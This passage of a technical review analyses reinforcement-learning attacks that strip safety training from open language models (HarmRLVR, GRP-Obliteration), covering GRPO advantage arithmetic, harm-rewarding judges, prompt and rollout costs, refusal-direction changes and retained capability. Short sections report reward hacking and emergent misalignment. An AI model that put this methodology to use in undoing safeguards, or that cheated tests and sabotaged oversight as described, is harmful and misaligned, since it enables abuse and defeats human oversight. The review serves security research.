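PPO, the older algorithm, estimates its baseline with a second network about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computing. *DeepSeekMath* gives this as the main reason for the design, but it also means attackers need less memory and computing for reinforcement learning.

### Why the model's own variety matters

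If all four answers get the same score, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, so the formula is undefined. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. So if a model refuses a request all four times and the judge gives each refusal a zero, GRPO gets no reward signal from that prompt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics problems that a model never solves, and extends it to other common reinforcement learning algorithms.

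The weights may still move if the trainer has kept the divergence penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the rest of the update. In an attack, the penalty would pull the model back toward the safe model, or leave it where it was if training had not yet changed anything.

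Suppose that one answer in a hundred to some prompt is harmful. The chance that a group of four answers contains at least one harmful answer is $1 - 0.99^4$, or about 4%. In the other 96% of cases, all four answers are refusals, so the group has no variety and the model learns nothing from it. With 64 answers per question, the number that *DeepSeekMath* used for mathematics, the chance would be about 47%.

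The table extends the calculation to other rates, for a judge that scores each answer 0 or 1.

| Chance that a single answer is harmful | Groups of four with unequal scores |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 3.9% |

Training of this kind should therefore start slowly, speed up as harmful answers become common and slow down again when refusals have almost disappeared. If a share $p$ of the group scores 1, each of those answers gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each of the others gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For example, a single harmful answer among three refusals gets +1.73, and a single refusal among three harmful answers gets −1.73. The rarer kind of answer in a group gets the stronger push, which raises the probability of harmful answers early in training and lowers the probability of refusals late in training.

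Graded scores change this, because standardising discards the size of the differences. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. A model that never complies fully may still refuse less firmly in one answer than in the others, and if the judge scores that answer higher, training can reinforce it. The drawback is that standardising also amplifies noise. If a judge rates four equivalent refusals 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, GRPO reinforces the last one as strongly as it would if the difference were real.

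Feng and colleagues describe the same dependence in terms of entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model with high entropy writes varied answers, which the judge can score differently, and the attack relies on those differences. Where the answers vary probably matters too. Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens, so a model that varied its wording only after a fixed refusal phrase would give an attacker little to reward. The safety-trained models they tested sometimes complied before any attack, but their compliance rates are averages over many requests, and a model could comply often with a few requests and almost never with the rest.

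### A score that rises with harm

Turning this algorithm into an attack takes a change of prompts and a change of score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, train the model to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\,\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, h(x, y)$$

where $H$ is a set of harmful requests and $h(x, y)$ is a score that goes up as the answer becomes more harmful. The inner sum is the average score of the answers that the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, would write to a request. To run supervised harmful fine-tuning for comparison, Liu and colleagues first had to generate harmful answers with another model whose refusals had been removed, and they used the same answers for the reversed-preference attack. The reward-based attack needed only the requests.

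Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a similar method, GRP-Obliteration, and report that one request with no answer attached was enough to undo safety training. According to Microsoft (2026), the judge in their attack gives higher scores to answers that carry out the request more directly and lower scores to cautious answers and refusals. The attack uses those scores to update the model, which then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

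DPO can suppress refusals without producing useful answers. Liu and colleagues saw their DPO-trained models repeat the harmful request instead of answering it. A reward-based attack is less prone to this failure because each cycle scores fresh answers. If a model started repeating requests under GRPO, the repetitions would appear in its next group of answers, and a competent judge would score them low.

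The same algorithm can make a model safer. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) applied GRPO with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is safe. The HarmBench attack success rate fell to 4.0% and 15.3% in two settings on a Llama model, and to about a fifth of its original level on a Qwen model. Calls to the judge cost about $2 per run. But all 15 Llama checkpoints trained on this reward alone did worse than the original model in a comparison of general helpfulness. Adding a reward for helpful answers to ordinary prompts removed most of this loss. Converting the judge's probability to a yes or no weakened the safety effect, which fits the arithmetic above, since yes-or-no scores leave more groups in which every answer gets the same score.

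Reversing the sign of every score in a group reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size. The answers that a safety reward pushes down hardest are therefore the ones that the opposite reward pushes up hardest. TechRadar's *Microsoft researchers crack AI guardrails with a single prompt* quotes the Microsoft researchers making the same observation. Liu and colleagues write that current training methods cannot perceive the moral meaning of a reward. The update contains only the scores and the model's probabilities, so harm or safety enters the calculation only through the judge.

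### What does the scoring

The published attacks use two kinds of judge. Feng and colleagues reward the model with a moderation model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe content. People build such classifiers to keep harmful text out, but an attacker can train a model to maximise the same output. Liu and colleagues use a general language model to rate how harmful each answer is as a response to the request.

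The choice of grader affects what the model learns. A classifier is consistent and takes little compute, but some classifiers respond more to a text's subject than to whether it helps anyone. Wan and colleagues found a moderation tool that flagged refusals about bombs, and using that tool as a training reward would reinforce those refusals. A general language model can check whether the answer does what the request asked, but it takes more compute and may have safety training that affects its ratings. Liu and colleagues repeated their attack with a different general model as the judge and got nearly as strong a result, so their method at least doesn't depend on the quirks of a single model.

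They also used a third model, from a different developer, to measure harm after training, and they checked its ratings against human ones. This partly addresses the problem of a model learning to exploit its judge's mistakes, but it wouldn't catch mistakes that the two judges share.

The name *HarmRLVR* refers to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. The attack uses the algorithm that made verifiable rewards popular, but its reward is a language model's rating of how harmful an answer is, which cannot be verified in this way. Results about ordinary verifiable rewards therefore don't apply to it.

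### Rewards for correct mathematics and code

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (November 2025), Cho, Song and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning mostly does not damage safety when the reward is harmless. They compared models before and after training on mathematics or code, using five sets of harmful requests and two judges. Six models were trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and two by supervised training on worked mathematical solutions. All eight started from versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family.

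According to the HarmBench classifier, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised training. The other judge's harm score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.02 after reinforcement learning and rose by 0.83 after supervised training. The table gives the HarmBench rates on the largest set, which has 1,000 requests.

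| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement, mathematics (related algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
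| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, mathematics (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, mathematics (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The average decline comes mostly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most of the harmful requests to begin with. Reinforcement learning slightly raised the rates of all three "Instruct" models, which most resemble a finished assistant. Two of these increases could be noise. The increase in the 32-billion-parameter model, from 9.9% to 15.7%, is about four standard errors, but the same model showed no consistent rise on the four smaller sets of requests. Reinforcement learning seems to have done far less damage than supervised training, but it may have done some.

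The comparison also changes the training data along with the method. The two supervised models learned from data that other groups had assembled, and they differ by 23 points on this set. Supervised training on other worked solutions might have done less harm. All the evidence comes from one model family, and most of the researchers worked at Amazon, which sells a reinforcement fine-tuning service.

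Cho and colleagues also offer a theory. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and divergence penalty, each type of answer $r$ ends up with probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{\,g(r)/\beta}$$

where $g(r)$ is the chance that this type of answer succeeds at the task. This has the same form as the ideal solution for DPO. Let $s(r)$ be the chance that the answer is safe and write $w = e^{g/\beta}$. The average safety of the model then changes by

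$$\frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

If success at the task is unrelated to safety, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. This result is limited because the theorem considers each prompt separately and assumes that rewarding the model for mathematics does not change its behaviour on other prompts. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, which is how harmless supervised training can weaken refusals. The evidence that reinforcement learning affects other prompts less than supervised training does therefore comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

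When an attacker rewards harm, success and safety are opposites, so the covariance in the formula is strongly negative. Suppose a model refuses a request 99% of the time and answers it harmfully 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the harmful answer and 0 for the refusal. With a penalty strength of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model gives the harmful answer 99.6% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, it does so 2.7% of the time. A strong enough penalty would block the attack even with a perfectly harmful reward, but it would also restrict what an honest customer could teach the model.

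A reward for working code can also be harmful if the model can earn it by cheating, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. The evidence on its effects is mixed. Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that the model that learned to cheat also became misaligned more broadly. Later safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests but not in agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions on its own. OpenAI found no broad misalignment in a model that cheated on real coding problems, but did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that came to cheat frequently through reinforcement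 learning alone but did not become broadly misaligned.

### Rewards for wrong answers

A reward can make a model harmful even if it isn't defined in terms of harm. OpenAI researchers tested this in 2025 by rewarding models for incorrect answers. The experiment built on work by Betley and colleagues, who had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The earlier studies had used supervised training on answers written by a model that had been told to be wrong, so the trained models might have picked up a bad attitude from the text itself. Training on scores is a stricter test because a score carries much less information than a written answer.

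Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning in four areas: code, health, law and car maintenance. In each area, one grader rewarded inaccurate or insecure answers and another rewarded accurate ones. They repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" version of o3-mini that OpenAI had trained without safety data. They measured misalignment by asking each model 44 questions outside the training task, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, and they checked samples by hand.

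The models rewarded for wrong answers became steadily more misaligned and less coherent as training went on, so the researchers reported results for the last version of each model that stayed under a fixed limit on incoherent answers. Misalignment was significant in many areas and substantially higher in the helpful-only models. In their written reasoning, some models also referred to a different persona, such as a "bad boy", much more often than models rewarded for correct advice did. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes the result to the variety of characters that a model learns in pretraining. Rewarding bad advice strengthens the characters that would give it, along with their other traits.

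In supervised training, safety-trained and helpful-only versions of GPT-4o became about equally misaligned. In reinforcement learning, helpful-only models became clearly more misaligned than safety-trained ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model's behaviour matters more when training uses the model's own answers. We would expect this if, as in the account of GRPO above, a reward can only strengthen answers that the model already gives sometimes. The difference also suggests that safety training offers some protection against harmful rewards, though not enough to prevent misalignment.

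The 44 questions test whether a model produces malicious ideas without being asked for them, not whether it complies with requests for help with a crime, so these figures are not attack success rates. A model could become misaligned in this sense and still refuse many harmful requests, or stop refusing them while remaining pleasant in ordinary conversation.

Rewards for good conduct may generalise in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic situations to see whether it would spread to situations outside the training data. OpenAI reports that it did, though the company was testing its own models and chose which traits counted as beneficial.

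### Rewards for dangerous skill

Besides removing a model's refusals, an attacker may want to make it better at something dangerous. Feng and colleagues treat this as a further aim of the attack and built WMDP-Evil, a benchmark for it, from an existing set of questions about hazardous knowledge. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for a similar purpose when it tested how harmful its open model gpt-oss could become.

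The reward here works as it does in mathematics training, giving points for correct answers to hard questions, but in a dangerous subject. This is a different problem from removing refusals. A safety-trained model can usually already write the harmful answer but seldom does, so training only has to make an existing kind of answer more common. To improve a skill, training has to find answers that are better than the model's usual ones and reinforce those. *DeepSeekMath* shows that GRPO can do this, since its model improved on every mathematics benchmark in the study, including ones outside the training set. But it trained on about 144,000 questions, while Liu and colleagues used 64 requests to remove refusals.

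The judge is also harder to build when it must reward skill rather than compliance. A general language model can detect whether an answer complies with a request, but in a specialised subject it may lack the knowledge to distinguish a correct answer from a merely plausible one. Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty, but someone must already have the answers. A score also cannot supply facts that the model never learned. If none of its answers contains the missing fact, every answer in the group fails and there is nothing to reinforce. Reinforcement learning therefore seems likely to do more for reasoning with existing knowledge than for filling gaps in it.

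### No labels to poison

Label flipping works because someone other than the trainer supplies the preferences. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who corrupt successive stages of training. They left out GRPO because they consider it robust to this kind of attack by design. The model writes its own answers and a fixed rule scores them, so training uses no outside preference labels. They mention one exception, a 2025 study by Blagoev and colleagues of decentralised training, in which many untrusted computers generate the answers and an attacker who controls one can insert bad examples.

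Their argument depends on the reward coming from a fixed rule. Sanderson and colleagues say GRPO eliminates the learned reward model, but *DeepSeekMath* scored its answers with a trained one. The labels for that model came from checking mathematical answers, so they are hard to corrupt. If a developer trains the reward model on human preferences instead, flipped labels can corrupt it, as they did the reward models of Entezami and Naseh. GRPO will then optimise the language model toward the corrupted score.

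When the score comes from a fixed rule, whoever writes the rule controls the result, and reinforcement fine-tuning services ask the customer to write it. An annotator who flips a few labels has to outweigh everyone else's honest ones, at least on some kind of prompt, and $d^*$ measures how far they get. Someone who writes the scoring rule has no honest labels to outweigh, because the rule scores every answer to every prompt. A person who can edit the rule or replace the judge can therefore have the same effect as reversing every label in preference training, without writing an answer or changing a dataset.

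## How much data each attack needs

An attacker who writes the scoring rule does not have to write any harmful answers, but the training then requires more of other resources. Papers usually compare attacks by the number of training examples, which can mislead because an example in reinforcement learning is only a request, and the model may write hundreds of answers to it during training.

### Four costs

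"Sample efficiency" covers at least four separate requirements. Every attack needs prompts and computing time, and some also need written harmful answers to those prompts. Reinforcement learning also needs rollouts, each of which a judge has to score.

Prompts are the easiest item to obtain, since public safety benchmarks contain hundreds of harmful requests. *HarmRLVR*, by Liu and colleagues, tested three attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows what each attack used and how often it succeeded.

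| | Supervised | Reversed-preference (DPO) | Reward-based (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Written harmful answers | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Judged rollouts | 0 | 0 | 25,600 |
| Attack success rate | 84.28% | 42.41% | 96.86% |

The reward-based attack needed no written answers, but a judge had to score its 25,600 rollouts, which were four answers to each of 64 prompts, repeated over 100 passes. A run of this size took about an hour and a half on four high-end Nvidia processors, or six processor-hours. The supervised run needed no judge and went over its 64 written answers 25 times, for a total of 1,600 training examples. Liu and colleagues do not give its running time, but it was presumably much shorter.

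Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how hard the written answers are to get. Liu and colleagues got theirs from an open, unrestricted model with 27 billion parameters, so doing without them would have spared little effort. It would matter more when the target is more capable than any unrestricted model, because imitation may teach the target to answer like the weaker model, while a reward-based attack draws on the target's own ability. None of the experiments described here tested this, and all the target models in *HarmRLVR* were smaller than the model that wrote the answers.

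Written answers can also replace some of the rollouts. When Liu and colleagues ran supervised training before the reward-based attack, the success rate rose faster at the start but ended at about the same level as with the reward-based attack alone.

### Sixty-four prompts without answers

*HarmRLVR* appeared in October 2025 and covers five open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Three are ordinary assistants, and two are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. All except the DeepSeek model had received dedicated safety training. The 64 training prompts spanned 16 categories and came from AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark that takes its risk categories from regulations and policies.

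Liu and colleagues tested the attacked models on the 520 AdvBench requests and 300 of the HEx-PHI requests. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table shows the average across the two benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the published numbers of prompts, answers and passes.

| Model | Before | After supervised | After reward-based | Judged rollouts |
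|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.8% | 84.3% | 96.9% | 25,600 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 97.8% | 25,600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.5% | 79.6% | 94.8% | 51,200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0% | 84.5% | 96.5% | 51,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 89.7% | 94.1% | 204,800 |

The reward-based attack beat supervised training on every model, by 11 points on average, and on Llama-3 it also won on HarmBench and JailbreakBench. But the strict threshold of 5 may make the gap look wider than it is in practice. The average harm score on Llama-3 was 4.81 after supervised training and 4.96 after the reward-based attack. The supervised answers that scored below 5 must therefore have averaged about 3.8, so fewer than one in ten of them can have been outright refusals, and most were harmful answers that left something out.

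Liu and colleagues noticed the same difference when they read the answers. Models from supervised training often kept disclaimers or avoided a direct answer, while models from the reward-based attack answered harmful requests as if they were routine questions. A disclaimer may keep an answer from getting the top score without making it less useful to somebody who means harm. The disclaimers may also have come from the 64 written answers used in supervised training, in which case a different set would have given a different supervised score.

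The supervised figure is somewhat doubtful for another reason. Liu and colleagues searched for good supervised settings and, for both methods, reported the version of the model that scored as most harmful on their own evaluation, which makes both methods look more effective than they are. In the published search on Llama-3, the supervised success rate peaked at 81% and dropped to 66% with longer training, yet the main comparison reports 84% after even longer training. These numbers are hard to reconcile, and the true supervised rate could be several points away from the published one.

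With enough written answers, supervised attacks evidently reach about the same success rates as the reward-based attack. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that supervised attacks with 500 harmful examples raised success rates on three models to between 98.5% and 99.1%. With 1,000 examples, the rates were 99.4% to 100%. The comparison with *HarmRLVR* is rough because the evaluations differ, but it suggests that the reward-based attack has an advantage only with small datasets.

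How small they can be is clearer from a test in which Liu and colleagues varied the number of prompts on Llama-3.

| Prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89.10% |
| 20 | 91.40% |
| 43 | 93.87% |
| 64 | 96.86% |
| 314 | 98.15% |

Ten prompts without answers did better than 64 prompts with written answers, and 304 more prompts added only nine points. Liu and colleagues did not run supervised training on ten examples for comparison. The closest figures are Qi and colleagues' ten-example results from 2023, on much older models.

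An attack that uses few prompts can still need many rollouts, especially against a model that refuses firmly. On Llama-3, quadrupling the number of answers per prompt barely changed the success rate (96.86% against 96.95%). On Qwen3, it raised the rate from 84.04% to 94.07%. Supervised training reached 89.7% on Qwen3, so the reward-based attack beat it only with four times as many rollouts. This is expected from the arithmetic of GRPO when a model nearly always refuses.

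Liu and colleagues conclude that Qwen3's written reasoning also gave it some protection, because the attack always worked better with reasoning switched off when the number of answers per prompt was the same. With four answers per prompt and a judge that scored only the final answer, the attack succeeded 69.71% of the time with reasoning and 91.51% without it. The 84.04% above came from a judge that scored both the reasoning and the answer.

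The attack omits the divergence penalty to make it more severe. Restoring the penalty cut the success rate on Llama-3 from 96.86% to 94.07% in one version and to 87.21% in another.

Both attacks succeeded less often with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The supervised attack's success rate fell to 64.26%, averaged over the five models, while the reward-based attack's fell only to 95.07%. The reward-based runs took 500 passes with LoRA instead of 100 or 200, which cancels some of the compute saved.

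The 42.41% success rate for reversed preferences is based on much less evidence. It comes from one model, Llama-3, and from the DPO training that left it repeating requests. The paper describes how the team tuned supervised and reward-based training, but not DPO. A better-tuned run, or one with more pairs, might have done much better. In this study, DPO did worse than the best prompt-based attack, which succeeded 70.0% of the time without changing the model.

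### One mild prompt, fifteen models

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) cut the number of prompts to one. They attacked fifteen open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. Each model wrote eight answers at a time, and GPT-4.1 judged them. Credit for harm and detail was proportional to how directly the answer addressed the request, so an off-topic answer earned nothing. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they kept a small divergence penalty.

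Each model was trained twice, once on part of AdvBench and once on a single request about disinformation. Microsoft describes that request as relatively mild, with no mention of violence, illegal activity or explicit content.

Each attack's score is its success rate multiplied by the share of the model's original ability that remained. This score averaged 81% for the full prompt set and 79% for the single prompt. Two methods that edit a model's weights directly did worse. Abliteration, which removes an internal direction associated with refusal, scored 69%. TwinBreak, which deletes safety-related parameters that it finds by pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones, scored 58%.

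The choice of prompts seems to matter little. On three of the models, Russinovich and colleagues repeatedly halved the training set down to one prompt, and the attack stayed effective at every size. Training on StrongREJECT instead of AdvBench changed the average success rate on these models by five points or less.

A single prompt still produces many training examples, though. The researchers copied the prompt across parallel processes and usually made one to ten passes over it, with eight answers each time. They do not report the number of copies or the running time, so the number of rollouts the judge scored is unknown. The AdvBench runs usually made at most one and a half passes over 520 prompts, or 6,240 judged rollouts, about a quarter of what Liu and colleagues used on Llama-3. The judge, GPT-4.1, is a hosted commercial model, so its provider received all these harmful answers and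 had a chance to notice the attack.

The model that changed most was gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model. After training on the single prompt, the attack's success rate on Sorry-Bench rose from 13% to 93%, and the model answered most requests in all 44 categories shown. Each category has only about ten requests, so the rates for single categories are rough, but the overall rise is far too large for this to matter.

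The same model's score on StrongREJECT rose less, from 0.2% to 45.7%. StrongREJECT's evaluator gives each answer a compliance score between 0 and 1, so a partial answer counts for less than a full one. Across the fifteen models, the single prompt led to scores between 46% and 72% on StrongREJECT and between 78% and 97% on AdvBench. The attacked models seem to have complied with some requests without answering them well. Some of the models also had little safety training for the attack to undo. The three distilled DeepSeek models already answered between 36% and 55% of the AdvBench requests before the attack.

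The single prompt's lead over weight editing is smaller than the combined scores suggest. For abliteration, Russinovich and colleagues used edited models that other people had published, and the four Ministral ones solved fewer than one in five grade-school mathematics problems. One of the four, judging by its name, came from an older Ministral release than the one under test. Across all fifteen models, the published success rates on the five safety benchmarks average 83% for the single prompt and 77% for abliteration. Without the four Ministral models, the averages are 83% and 82%. Abliteration had the higher success rate on all four Qwen models. TwinBreak's 58% covers only ten models, because its code did not support the others.

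Russinovich and colleagues discuss earlier supervised attacks but do not run one, so their results cannot show that a reward-based attack does better than supervised training on the same data. A supervised attack that trains on a single written answer might do much worse. Training on many different answers to the one request, which would resemble what GRPO does, might do nearly as well.

A harmless experiment shows how to separate these possibilities. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model by supervised learning on sampled answers that a checker has accepted. Both methods trained a small Qwen model on a counting task with the same prompts and checker, and two of the three comparisons also used the same number of rollouts. GRPO finished 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points ahead. Running the supervised method for three rounds closed about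 30% of the largest gap. Because the experiment used one synthetic task and one model, we can't infer the size of the gap in harmful training from it, but the same design would work there. Neither Liu's team nor Russinovich's ran such a comparison.

Microsoft says that safety training reduces harmful output in many real deployments and that the weakness appears when someone trains the model further. It does not conclude from these results that current safety training is ineffective.

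### Why one prompt might be enough

Surprisingly, training on one request about disinformation can weaken refusals on violent crime or malware. The simplest explanation is that refusals are similar across topics, as the stock openings that Qi and colleagues found suggest. If a model begins its refusals of every kind of harmful request with the same few phrases, training that makes those phrases rarer for one request will probably make them rarer for others.

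The same attack spread less well to other kinds of harm in an image generator. Russinovich and colleagues trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion on 200 prompts for sexual content. The share of harmful images rose from 56% to nearly 90% in that category, but much less, and less consistently, for violent and disturbing images. They suggest that refusal in a language model works like a switch, and that turning it off exposes abilities from pretraining, while an image model may never have learned some of the harmful concepts. This explanation fits the shared-refusal account, but it is a guess about one image model.

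They also tested whether the one-prompt attack changed how the model judges harm. They asked Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 Sorry-Bench requests from 0 to 9, before and after the attack. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. Ratings fell for 93% of the requests and rose for 3%, and the drop did not depend much on the category. A model that sees harmful requests in general as less harmful would have less reason to refuse any of them.

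However, the ratings are themselves answers from the model, so rewarding it for complying without caution may have changed how it answers questions about harm without changing how it represents harm internally. The ratings also fell too little to explain the loss of refusals by themselves. After the attack, the average rating was still above the middle of the scale, but the attack success rate averaged about 76% across the five safety benchmarks. The model evidently complied with many requests it still rated as harmful.

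Supervised attacks may barely change how a model represents harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. They found that activations at the end of the user's request mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, while activations just before the answer begins mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. After they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but activations at the end of those requests still indicated harm almost as strongly as before.

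The two findings do not strictly conflict, because the models, training methods and measurements all differ. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked models directly whether a request could cause harm, and altered their activations while they answered. Weakening the refusal direction did not change the models' judgement that a request was harmful, but weakening the harmfulness direction did. If Gemma3-12B works in the same way, a two-point fall in its ratings suggests that the one-prompt attack changed more than refusal. Testing this would require measuring the harmfulness direction before and after the attack, which Russinovich and colleagues did not do.

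Russinovich and colleagues measured refusal in a different model, Gemma2-9B. They built on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which found that adding a single direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, such as one to describe the health benefits of yoga. They estimated four such directions before the attack and four after it, and the average angle between the two sets was 29.2 degrees. An angle of 0 degrees would mean that the sets span the same space, and 90 degrees that they have nothing in common.

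They then tested how the directions affect refusals, using 42 harmful requests that the original model always refused. The model refused only 12 after they removed its own four directions, and 26 after they removed the attacked model's directions instead. It refused 20 when they replaced its directions with the attacked model's. The two sets therefore overlap, but the attacked model's directions account for less of the original model's refusals.

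It is harder to say whether 29 degrees is a large change, because estimates of a refusal direction vary with the requests used to make them, even for the same model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) re-estimated one direction from 100 small random samples, and the estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reference direction (an angle of about 16 degrees). *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found similarities above 0.9 (angles below about 26 degrees) for two models, one of them Gemma-2-9B.

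So 29 degrees is probably more than sampling noise, but not by a wide margin. Both baselines are also for single directions. A set of four is likely to include weaker directions, which are harder to estimate precisely from the 162 requests Russinovich and colleagues used. They do not report the angle between two estimates from the same model, which would be the natural comparison.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also moves refusal directions. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models on ordinary reasoning and dialogue data. The refusal direction drifted steadily in all three, most sharply early in training. Limiting the drift reduced the loss of safety, so the drift probably contributes to that loss. But because harmless supervised training also rotates the refusal direction, the rotation in Gemma2-9B cannot explain why a reward-based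 attack should need only one prompt.

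## How much ability the attacked model keeps

An attack success rate does not measure how much ability the attacked model keeps. Papers often claim that these attacks preserve "capability", which can mean three things. Ordinary skill is what the model can do on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics. Harmful competence is how well it carries out harmful tasks once it stops refusing them, using knowledge it already had. New dangerous skill is an ability the original model would have lacked even if it had been willing to help.

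Ordinary ability is the easiest to measure, because the original and attacked models both answer harmless test questions. Harmful ability is harder to measure, because the original model refuses many of the questions, so its low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. If the score rises after an attack, the model can appear to have gained dangerous abilities even if the attack only removed the refusals.

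### Equal computing time

Feng and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the supervised and reward-based attacks, in a paper due to appear at the CCS security conference in November 2026. They gave both attacks the same hardware and roughly the same training time. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using two high-end Nvidia processors, supervised training took about 45 minutes and the reward-based attack took 50. They tried supervised training at three learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights) and the reward-based attack at one.

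They measured harm with the StrongREJECT requests and a safety classifier other than the one that supplied the reward. They tested ordinary skill on 500 grade-school problems from GSM8K, 500 competition problems from MATH, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. The table gives percentages for two of their three models.

| Model | Training | Attack success | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
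|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 5.8 | 89.4 | 70.4 | 57.2 |
| | Supervised, low rate | 30.0 | 87.6 | 70.8 | 57.1 |
| | Supervised, middle rate | 65.5 | 33.2 | 61.0 | 49.6 |
| | Supervised, high rate | 68.1 | 49.4 | 52.6 | 45.8 |
| | Reward-based | 78.6 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 57.1 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 20.1 | 73.0 | 52.0 | 42.6 |
| | Supervised, low rate | 69.0 | 74.2 | 49.2 | 38.6 |
| | Supervised, middle rate | 64.9 | 70.4 | 41.4 | 35.8 |
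| | Supervised, high rate | 70.9 | 43.2 | 25.6 | 38.0 |
| | Reward-based | 83.7 | 75.0 | 52.6 | 41.4 |

Supervised training on Qwen2.5-7B involved a trade-off between attack success and accuracy. The middle rate, a common choice, removed most refusals, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.4% to 33.2%. At the low rate, the model kept nearly all its accuracy, but the attack succeeded less than half as often. The reward-based attack succeeded most often and caused no measurable loss of accuracy, since a difference of two or three points on 500 problems could be chance. Results on a smaller Qwen model were much the same.

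Ministral fits this account less well. Supervised training at the low rate already reached a success rate of 69.0%, about the same as at the high rate, and accuracy on GSM8K did not fall. An attacker using supervised training on this model therefore did not have to choose between harm and skill, since the low rate lost only about four points on MMLU-Pro. The reward-based attack was still better, by about 15 points of attack success and three points on MMLU-Pro. Feng and colleagues also started with a less safe model here, because the original Ministral already answered a fifth of the requests harmfully.

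Equal computing time is also a debatable standard of fairness. A supervised attack needs little training, so running it as long as a reward-based attack gives it more time to damage the model's abilities. The paper describes its data inconsistently. According to the main text, both attacks used the same dataset, from which the reward-based attack drew 4,000 requests. One appendix says that supervised training went over 15,000 written answers twice, but another reports 500 updates, which fits 4,000 answers better. Either way, the supervised models trained on between 8,000 and 30,000 examples, counting repeats, while Liu and colleagues needed only 2,560 for the same Qwen model.

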